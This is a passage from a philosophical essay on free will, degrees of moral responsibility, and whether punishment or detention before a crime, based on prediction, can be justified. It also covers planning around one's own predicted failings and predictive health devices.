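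To find out whether a machine has goals, List draws on Daniel Dennett, who held that anything is an agent if we can predict it usefully and in detail by attributing beliefs and desires to it. On this test, one kind of predictability counts in favour of agency. Someone who assumes that a chess program wants to protect its queen can predict many of its moves, but attributing desires to a falling leaf doesn't help anyone predict its path. List expects many people to think that this test makes agency depend too much on the observer. He would ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view the system as an agent that makes choices.

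His conditions explain why courts treat a planned crime differently from an injury someone causes while sleepwalking. But the conditions are not enough for moral responsibility, because a machine could meet all three without understanding why it is wrong to hurt anyone. Sceptics can also agree that people meet the conditions, but they deny that this makes anyone deserve punishment.

### Acts that come from character

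David Hume thought that responsibility depends on a regular connection between character and conduct. An act is over in a moment, he argued, and cannot reflect well or badly on a person unless it comes from something lasting in her. R. E. Hobart went further in 1934, writing that if a man's act were undetermined, it would be as if his legs suddenly carried him somewhere he did not want to go, and nobody could fairly praise or blame him for that.

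This fits much ordinary praise. If a woman hands in a lost wallet and a friend tells her, "I knew you would," she will probably take it as a compliment. When the Church asked Martin Luther to renounce his criticisms, he supposedly answered that he could do no other. List reports that Dennett took this as a free choice by someone who could not have chosen differently. List thinks Luther could have chosen differently, but only by abandoning his values. On either view, people who knew Luther's values could have predicted his answer, and it was still his own.

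Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Physics* (2008) defends a similar position, which he calls "Requiredism". It holds that choice and moral responsibility require determinism, or at least patches of it. He argues that people are part of the physical world, so a person and physics can both determine the same outcome. Asking which of them did makes no more sense than asking whether your hand picked up a cup or only your fingers did. He thinks people miss this because they picture themselves and physics as rivals for control of the future. He also argues that people could not determine the future if nothing did, because choosing, planning and acting on a plan require a world in which some things reliably lead to others.

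All three arguments give strong reason to think that a person's values must reliably influence her decisions, and her decisions her movements, but they do not show that these connections must be free of chance. A surgeon whose hand failed to move as she intended once in a billion times would still be in control of it. Kane does not want decisions to be chaotic either, since his torn chooser acts for her own reasons whichever option she chooses. Philippa Foot objected in 1957 that people can act from a motive even if the motive does not determine what they do. People also blame each other for acts that are out of character. If a gentle man hits his son, those who know him do not excuse him on the grounds that they could never have predicted it.

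Determinism alone would not be enough for responsibility on Hume's view. In the example of the number that doubles every minute, the starting number fixes every answer the agent gives, but the answers do not depend on anything the agent cares about. Praise and blame seem to require that what an agent does depends on what it cares about. This dependence often makes people fairly predictable to their friends, so some predictability is a normal side effect of acting responsibly rather than a further requirement.

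### Degrees of responsibility when the outcome is fixed

It may seem that if earlier causes fix an outcome, nobody can be more responsible for it than anyone else. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define degrees of responsibility that differ between people even in a deterministic model. In the model, background conditions fix how each person votes, and the votes fix who wins. Roughly, a vote is a cause of the result if the result would depend on it, perhaps after some of the other votes had changed. If *k* is the smallest number of other votes that must change first, the voter's degree of responsibility is

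1/(*k* + 1).

Suppose Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0. No voter could have changed the result alone. But if five of the others had voted for Mr G, the score would have been 6 to 5, and any one of Mr B's remaining supporters could have made him lose by switching. So *k* is 5, and each of the eleven voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If Mr B wins by 6 to 5, each of his six supporters could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The five who voted for Mr G have a degree of 0.

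| Result | Other votes that must change first | Degree for each winning voter |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 9 to 2 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 7 to 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 to 5 | 0 | 1 |

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a variant in which one person controls eight votes and another controls three, and both support Mr B. The first person has a degree of responsibility of 1, because their eight votes decide the result. The second has a degree of 1/2, because the three votes would become decisive if the first person split the eight evenly.

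To calculate these degrees, one changes a vote in the model and works out who would then have won. The calculation does not require that the voter could actually have voted differently, so it works even if each vote was settled before the voter was born. The results also broadly match how people allocate responsibility, according to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016).

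These degrees measure *causal* responsibility, and Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the intentions and alternatives that moral judgement needs. A voter who misread the ballot paper has the same 1/6 as one who voted out of malice. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the unanimous vote and to 6 in the closest one, so they are not shares of a fixed total. If eleven officials vote unanimously to condemn a man they know to be innocent, each has a degree of only 1/6, but it would be strange if each deserved less punishment because all the others had joined in.

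Knowledge matters to blame as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion that she had no reason to expect. Chockler and Halpern allow for this with a separate *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to have, given what she knew or ought to have known. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. Only one has live bullets, and none knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

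A later proposal, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), adds alternatives and what they would have cost. For each alternative, it multiplies the reduction in the probability of the bad outcome by

(*N* − extra cost of the alternative)/*N*,

where a larger *N* gives less weight to cost, and it takes the highest result. Suppose that stopping would have cut the chance of the cyclist lying hurt for an hour from 0.9 to 0.1, and would have cost Clara 2 units when *N* is 10. Her blameworthiness for walking on is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If stopping would have cost her 5 units, it falls to 0.4. This comes closer to ordinary moral judgement, but it treats stopping as an option without asking whether Clara's past left her able to take it. Nor does it follow from a score of 0.64 that she deserves to suffer at all.

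### What sceptics keep

Responsibility sceptics reject only desert, so they can accept all these measures and the difference between Ana and Ben. In *How to Live Well without Free Will* (2026), Caruso argues that people would be better off if they stopped believing that anyone ultimately deserves what they get. He thinks this belief encourages moral anger and helps to justify harsh punishment and economic inequality. Morality, love, friendship and forward-looking kinds of responsibility can, in his view, survive without it.

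Introducing his interview *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will*, the physicist Carroll (2026) notes that Caruso does not oppose enforcing the law or deny that people make choices. Carroll believes in free will, but found that he and Caruso disagreed mainly about what to call things. That may be true of the two of them, but it is not true of the whole dispute, because people who believe in desert can think it right to make a wrongdoer suffer when nobody benefits, and sceptics cannot.

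Even if nobody deserves blame or punishment, a court can still protect the shopkeeper from both thieves. It can try to reform Ana by giving her reasons to stop, since she responds to them, while Ben needs treatment for his compulsion. Ana can also repair some of the harm by admitting what she did, apologising and paying for the wine. All of this works better if people's responses are predictable, since reasoning with Ana would be pointless if it had no effect on her behaviour.

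Aaronson finds many discussions of this kind patronising. He complains that educated people agree on how they *should* treat criminals while assuming that "should" does not apply to the criminals. He cites a poem by Ambrose Bierce in which a philosopher calls hanging unjust because there is no free will, and the officers answer that they hang people because they must. Sceptics can reply that they reason with both officers and offenders, and that people can be persuaded even if their decisions have causes. But the complaint does apply to sceptics who take P. F. Strawson's objective attitude only towards offenders.

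Sceptics have more difficulty saying what limits the treatment of offenders if desert does not. Pereboom compares dangerous offenders to carriers of a serious disease. The carriers have done nothing to deserve isolation, but others may isolate them for protection, for no longer than necessary and in conditions as comfortable as possible. The comparison limits how harshly the state may treat Ana and Ben. But the state may quarantine a carrier before the carrier infects anyone, so the comparison does not explain why it should wait for a theft before detaining someone.

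## What may be done on a prediction, before the act

*Prepunishment* means punishing people for a crime before they have committed it. Christopher New argued in 1992 that this can be right. In his example, a man called Algy intends to break the speed limit tomorrow, and a police officer knows that he will. Algy will leave the country straight afterwards, so nobody will be able to fine him then. The officer fines him today. Algy pays, and he speeds the next morning.

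The obvious objection to the fine is that Algy is still innocent. New thinks this objection combines two rules. Hardly anyone would dispute the first, which forbids punishing people for crimes they never commit, but it permits the fine because Algy does go on to speed. The second forbids punishing people for crimes they have not committed *yet*. It rules out the fine, but it needs a defence because it lets Algy escape punishment altogether. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), the fine looks acceptable because the police know beyond reasonable doubt what Algy will do, which is the standard that criminal courts apply to past acts.

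Saul Smilansky replied in 1994 that Algy can still decide to keep to the limit, and that respecting him as a moral agent means leaving him that chance until the last moment. New answered that if we know he won't take the chance, waiting is an "empty gesture".

### A challenge to compatibilists

Smilansky's *Determinism and prepunishment* (2007) turned this exchange into an argument about free will. Suppose that determinism is true and the police can predict every crime. A compatibilist holds that Algy will speed freely and will deserve his punishment. We would normally wait to punish him because he might change his mind, but earlier causes already guarantee that he won't. So a compatibilist has no principled reason to wait, although most people find prepunishment abhorrent. Smilansky concludes that compatibilism is much more radical than its defenders admit, since they often say that determinism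 would make no real difference to morality. This would not make compatibilism false if New is right that common morality is mistaken about prepunishment.

Beebee (2008), in *Smilansky's Alleged Refutation of Compatibilism*, replied that the trouble comes from foreknowledge, not determinism. Suppose people have libertarian free will and the police have a time machine. The police travel to next week, watch Smith commit a crime, then return and punish him today. Nothing determined Smith's choice, but waiting for him to change his mind is as pointless as it was with Algy.

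Lake (2010), in *Compatibilist Objections to Prepunishment*, reaches the same result without a time machine. If Algy became a committed speeder through the self-forming choices that Robert Kane describes, Kane would hold him responsible even if his character now determines that he will speed. Kane then faces the same question about prepunishment as a compatibilist. If what matters is only that Algy is *able* to refrain, whether or not he will, many compatibilists can give the same answer, because they think he is able to refrain even if determinism is true. Lake concludes that either both compatibilists and libertarians like Kane can use Smilansky's objection to prepunishment or neither can.

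Smilansky replied to Beebee that determinism, not prediction, would permit the punishment. In a deterministic world, he wrote, "the crime, in a sense, is already there". Yaffe (2011), in *Prevention and Imminence, Pre-Punishment and Actuality*, points out that determinism does not imply this. It implies that the present guarantees the crime, but a determinist can still hold that future events are not yet real.

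*Free Will and Preactions* (Wiśniewski, 2009) argues that if the crime is already there today, as Smilansky's answer implies, it was also there before Algy formed any intention, and even before he was born. Wiśniewski thinks this leaves compatibilists with no good way to say how early is too early to punish. But they can refuse to punish an infant because an infant cannot recognise or respond to moral reasons, and this objection doesn't depend on when the crime happens. *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* (Kaiserman, 2023), which defends prepunishment, adds that punishing an old woman for a past crime would be just as repugnant as punishing an infant if she had lost both her memory of the crime and the capacity for remorse.

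### Whether desert can come before the act

Michael Robinson argued in 2010 that compatibilists can simply say that prepunishment punishes the innocent. Shatsky (2013), in *Why Compatibilists cannot resist Prepunishment*, sets out the two pairs of principles on which Robinson relied:

- Punishing a person for a crime is justified only if she deserves it, and she deserves it only if she committed the crime.
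- Punishing a person for a crime treats her as having committed it, and it is appropriate to treat something as having a feature only if it has that feature.

Determinism does not appear in any of these principles. Robinson added that knowing your father will die of a heart attack in five years does not justify burying him tomorrow.

Shatsky replies that a heart attack is not a crime, and that we may treat a friend as someone who is going to die even though she is not dead. But it is already true of her that she is going to die, so Robinson's principle allows us to treat her that way. It forbids only treating her as dead. Lam (2016), in *On Smilansky's Defense of Prepunishment*, defends Smilansky by arguing that the offender will certainly commit the offence and be responsible for it, so morality does not require anyone to wait before punishing. This assumes that someone can deserve punishment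 for an act before doing it, which Robinson denies. Robinson's principle is enough to answer Smilansky's claim that compatibilists have *no* principled objection to prepunishment, because compatibilists can consistently hold it.

Kaiserman doubts that the principle is true. A soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission may deserve honours before he sets off, and if he backs out at the last minute, many would say that he never deserved them. On one theory of desert, the good and bad things in a person's whole life should match her virtues and vices, in whatever order they come. Similarly, many legal systems let a buyer sue for breach of contract before the delivery date if the supplier makes clear that it will not deliver.

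These examples weaken the claim that desert always depends on the past. They are less convincing about punishment, because a mistaken honour hurts nobody and a supplier can get its money back, but Algy can't get back a night spent in prison.

### A punishment that prevents the crime

Suppose the officer locks Algy up tonight and holds him through tomorrow. Algy does not speed, so the prediction that he would speed tomorrow was false, and the officer has punished him for a crime that never happens. It was true only that Algy would have sped if left alone. Acting on a prediction, like disclosing it, can change the outcome, so the officer needs to know both what Algy will do if locked up and what he will do if left alone.

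| If left alone, Algy | If punished first, Algy | Result of punishing first |
|---|---|---|
| speeds | speeds | He goes on to commit the crime |
| speeds | does not speed | There is no crime to punish |
| does not speed | speeds | The punishment brings about the crime |
| does not speed | does not speed | There is no crime either way |

Under what Yaffe calls the Actuality Principle, a punishment is just only if the person actually commits the crime. Punishing Algy in advance violates this principle if the punishment stops him from speeding. Yaffe argues that, for anyone who bases punishment on desert, preventing the offence makes prepunishment worse, because Algy never comes to deserve what he suffered.

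Punishing someone in advance may also cause the crime. In Kaiserman's example, Jim jails Rosie for a future assault, which makes her so angry that she assaults him when she gets out. Stephen Kearns raised this possibility in 2008 and concluded that prepunishment is "so bizarre that it can be resisted by just about anybody" (quoted in Smilansky 2008, *Prepunishment for compatibilists*). According to Shatsky, Smilansky replied that he meant only cases in which the person fully intends the offence and will commit it whether or not anyone punishes him first. Tomlin's *Retributivism and Prepunishment* sets the same condition. This leaves only the version of Algy's case in which he speeds whether or not he is punished.

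Kearns doubted that even a perfect predictor would know what happens either way, since a forecast of the actual future does not show what would have happened otherwise. But a full model of Algy would show this, as it would for Ana and Ben. Ordinary knowledge may sometimes be enough, too. In Kaiserman's example, Algy has sped along the same road every day for twenty years and sees this as part of who he is, so one night in prison is unlikely to change that.

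A more practical objection is that an officer who can jail Algy tonight can also hold him for another day and prevent the offence. As long as that is possible, the officer does not know that Algy will speed. Kaiserman replies that Algy may be determined to speed as soon as he gets out, so that only a life sentence or constant surveillance would stop him. Either would be grossly disproportionate. The officer can therefore decide not to prevent the offence, conclude that it will happen, and punish Algy in advance. Kaiserman accepts that prepunishment is clearly defensible only if the police know that the crime will occur and that they will be unable to punish it justly afterwards.

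These conditions leave very few cases in which punishment before the act could be justified. Preventing a murder is worth almost any reasonable effort, so police could not justify letting one happen and punishing it beforehand. That leaves mainly offences too minor to be worth preventing. Yaffe would forbid punishing even these in advance, because nobody knows whether future events are already real, and so there is reasonable doubt about whether there is yet a crime to punish.

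### Threats that come too early

Greene (2021), in *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment*, argues that prepunishment may encourage crime rather than deter it, as many people assume it would. His example is a company called MegaTech that lets employees into its vault every Friday to collect their own pay. On Monday it predicts who would steal and fires them. An employee who reaches the vault on Friday knows she is no longer at risk of being fired, so the policy gives her no reason to take only what she is owed. As in Newcomb's problem, the prediction has already been made when she chooses.

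This matters most for people who obey rules only because they fear the consequences. The threat of later punishment would have kept them honest. The company correctly predicts that they would steal without it and fires them all.

Combining punishment before the act with punishment after it helps only if the later punishment stays likely. Suppose MegaTech catches 80% of would-be thieves on Monday and 10% of the rest after they steal. Anyone willing to steal then has an 82% chance of punishment (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1). If the company catches 10% beforehand and 80% of the rest afterwards, the chance is still 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). But an employee who reaches the vault without being caught faces a 10% risk under the first policy and an 80% risk under the second.

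Kaiserman would prepunish only those who would otherwise escape punishment. Suppose that of every 100 future murderers, the police could convict 60 afterwards and another 20 only beforehand, and would never catch the remaining 20. Prepunishing the middle group raises the overall chance of punishment from 60% to 80%. A man about to pull the trigger knows that he is not in that group, because he has not been jailed, so his risk is 60 out of 80, or 75%. But the police could produce the same 75% by sending the middle group a letter instead of jailing them, since anyone who had not received a letter could make the same calculation. Kaiserman therefore argues that the extra deterrence happens earlier, when people decide whom to associate with or whether to nurse a grudge.

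Greene also thinks the threat of punishment can affect only earlier choices. He suggests that no prediction should count until a person has taken a substantial step towards the crime, such as buying a gun. People could then avoid punishment by not taking that step.

### Prevention without punishment

Unlike punishment, detention or help that aims to prevent harm can be justified even if the crime never happens, since its aim is to stop the crime. It requires that the person would otherwise have done harm, but it does not imply that they deserve to suffer. It should therefore be as mild and short as safety allows, as with Pereboom's quarantine.

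If a forecaster expects Ana and Ben to steal wine again on Friday, the shopkeeper can lock up the bottles. Others can also reason with Ana and treat Ben before either steals again. Detaining either of them would be out of proportion to the theft of a bottle of wine, whether or not anyone deserves punishment.

Violent crimes are harder cases because detention may be proportionate to the harm, but real forecasts are uncertain. If each of 100 people has a 30% chance of committing a serious assault, detaining them all will stop about 30 who would have committed one and lock up about 70 who would not. No one can identify the 70 later, because a detained person who commits no assault might or might not have committed one if free. Some critics of retributive punishment hold that intentionally inflicting serious harm on someone is wrong unless the moral case for it is highly credible. *Expanding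 The Scope of The Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation* (Shaw, 2024) applies this standard to detention not meant as punishment. Yaffe argues that even certainty may not be enough, because in many cases the justification for harming someone to prevent an act is much weaker if the act is not imminent.

Conspiracy to murder is a crime, and so is preparing an act of terrorism, under a British law of 2006. Beebee's second reply to Smilansky was that many people approve of such laws because they prevent killings. She infers that ordinary opinion is less hostile to prepunishment than he claims. Smilansky answered that these laws punish people for what they have already done, such as conspiring.

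Greene (2022), in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*, supports Beebee with the case of John, whom detectives arrest as he approaches his ex-wife's house with a gun. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential model for American criminal law, John is guilty of attempted murder if he intended to kill her and took a substantial step towards doing so, but he has a defence if he freely and completely gave up the plan. Giving up should not matter if the law punishes the intention and the step in themselves, but it does matter if the law punishes what John would have done, because it shows that he would not have done it. A defender of Smilansky can answer that the law may recognise John's wrong without punishing it, perhaps to encourage people to stop. Greene accepts that both readings are plausible, so attempt law does not settle what most people think of prepunishment.

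### Planning around one's own failings

People also act on predictions about themselves. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White imagines asking a friend what he will do with a windfall. The friend agrees that he should save it, but says he will probably gamble it away. It seems irresponsible for him to talk about his own conduct as if he had no control over it, but ignoring one's known weaknesses seems irresponsible too.

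Suppose you ought to call your mother on Mother's Day and be kind to her, but you expect from experience to say something cruel. Should you send an email instead? Isaac Levi's claim that you can't predict a choice while deliberating about it doesn't answer this, because you are deliberating about whether to call and predicting a later choice, what you will say on the phone.

The philosopher Berislav Marušić objects that by predicting your cruelty you treat something that is up to you as if it were not. White replies that you are only accepting that a resolution you make now won't settle what you say later. You can still recognise that you would be choosing the words and would be to blame for them.

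One simple approach is to choose the option with the best expected result. Say a kind call is worth 10, an email 4 and a cruel call −10, and you have a 20% chance of staying kind if you call. Calling is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6, so emailing is better. But the same approach would also excuse Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. He expects to betray a friend's confidence eventually, so he reasons that he may as well do it tonight, when the story will get a good laugh.

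In White's solution, whether you may settle for second best depends on your reason for doing so. You email to spare your mother's feelings, which a kind call would also have done. Pierre's reason is the laugh, which he would have had to give up if he were a loyal friend. White therefore lets people use predictions of their own failings to limit the damage, but not to gain something they could not properly have pursued if they had expected to behave well. So if boredom is not a good enough reason to skip a kind call, the prediction can justify emailing to spare your mother's feelings, but not emailing because phone calls are boring.

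Attempting the best option can be right even when the agent expects to fail. White describes a criminal outside a police station who thinks he will probably lose his nerve and leave without confessing. He may still be right to go in, because confessing matters so much. White is less sure about Patty, who is giving up smoking but keeps an almost full packet to save $10 if she relapses. She is not taking advantage of her weakness, but keeping the packet makes a relapse more likely. White is inclined to think she should prioritize whatever helps her succeed.

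### Warnings that create duties

Some predictions concern a coming loss of control. *Cognitive Bioprediction and Moral Responsibility* (Prince, Walvisch and colleagues, 2026) discusses devices that use bodily measurements to forecast episodes of mental impairment. Some can detect signs of an epileptic seizure 10 to 20 minutes in advance. Others estimate how a diabetic person's blood sugar will change over the next two hours. Very low blood sugar can cause confusion or unconsciousness.

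Suppose two drivers pass out at six o'clock, lose all control, and each injure someone. One had no warning, but the other received a phone alert at five o'clock that she was at high risk, understood it, and drove anyway. Prince and colleagues argue that she can be responsible for the injury because she failed to take a reasonable precaution while she still could. People already judge drunk drivers this way. Unlike the forecaster's secret note about Clara, this prediction adds to responsibility because it reaches the person in time to change what she does. An incompatibilist can object that earlier causes also fixed her decision to ignore the warning. There are still forward-looking reasons to expect people to act on such warnings, since a warning protects others only if someone responds to it.

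In 2023, a man with diabetes drove into an outdoor dining area in Daylesford, Australia, and killed five people. At 5:19 pm his blood sugar was 2.9 millimoles per litre, where anything below 4 is low. His monitor sent repeated alerts. He tried to buy food, but the shop was full and turned him away. He drove off at 5:36 and crashed at about 6:07. The magistrate dismissed all 14 charges because the prosecution could not prove that he had acted voluntarily. Prince and colleagues stress that the monitor reported his current blood sugar and did not forecast it, so he may already have been impaired when the alerts came. If he had received a reliable forecast an hour earlier, the court would have had to consider what he did while he could still choose.

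They distinguish four ways a person can be at fault: not checking an available reading, ignoring a warning of present danger, ignoring a forecast, or failing to maintain a device they rely on. In each case the information must be reliable, understandable, and early enough for the person to take a reasonable precaution. Frequent false alarms weaken the duty to heed warnings, because people stop noticing them. The philosopher Neil Levy doubts more generally that we can fairly blame people for doing what seemed rational given what they believed. A driver may sincerely think her blood sugar is fine, but that excuse is harder to accept if her phone has just displayed a warning.

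A duty to *buy* such a device is more demanding. Prince and colleagues would impose it only on people with a high and recurring risk of seriously harming others, such as drivers with a history of severe episodes, and only if the device is effective and its cost is proportionate to the risk. They argue that if a government requires people to use these devices in order to drive or work, it should help pay for them. Without a subsidy, a predictive glucose monitor can cost about US$6,800 a year in the United States.
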